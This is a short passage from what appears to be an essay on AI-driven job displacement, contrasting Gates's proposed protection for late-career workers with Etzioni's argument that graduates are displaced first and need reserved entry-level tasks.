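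Gates's temporary protection is meant for people late in their careers, who would find it hardest to start again. But Etzioni (2026), in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, agrees with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first. A rule that protects existing staff until they retire doesn't help graduates looking for their first job, and it may discourage employers from hiring people they couldn't later replace. To help graduates, a government would also have to reserve some beginners' tasks for people, and employers would have to pay them, while they learned the profession, to do work that AI could do more cheaply.
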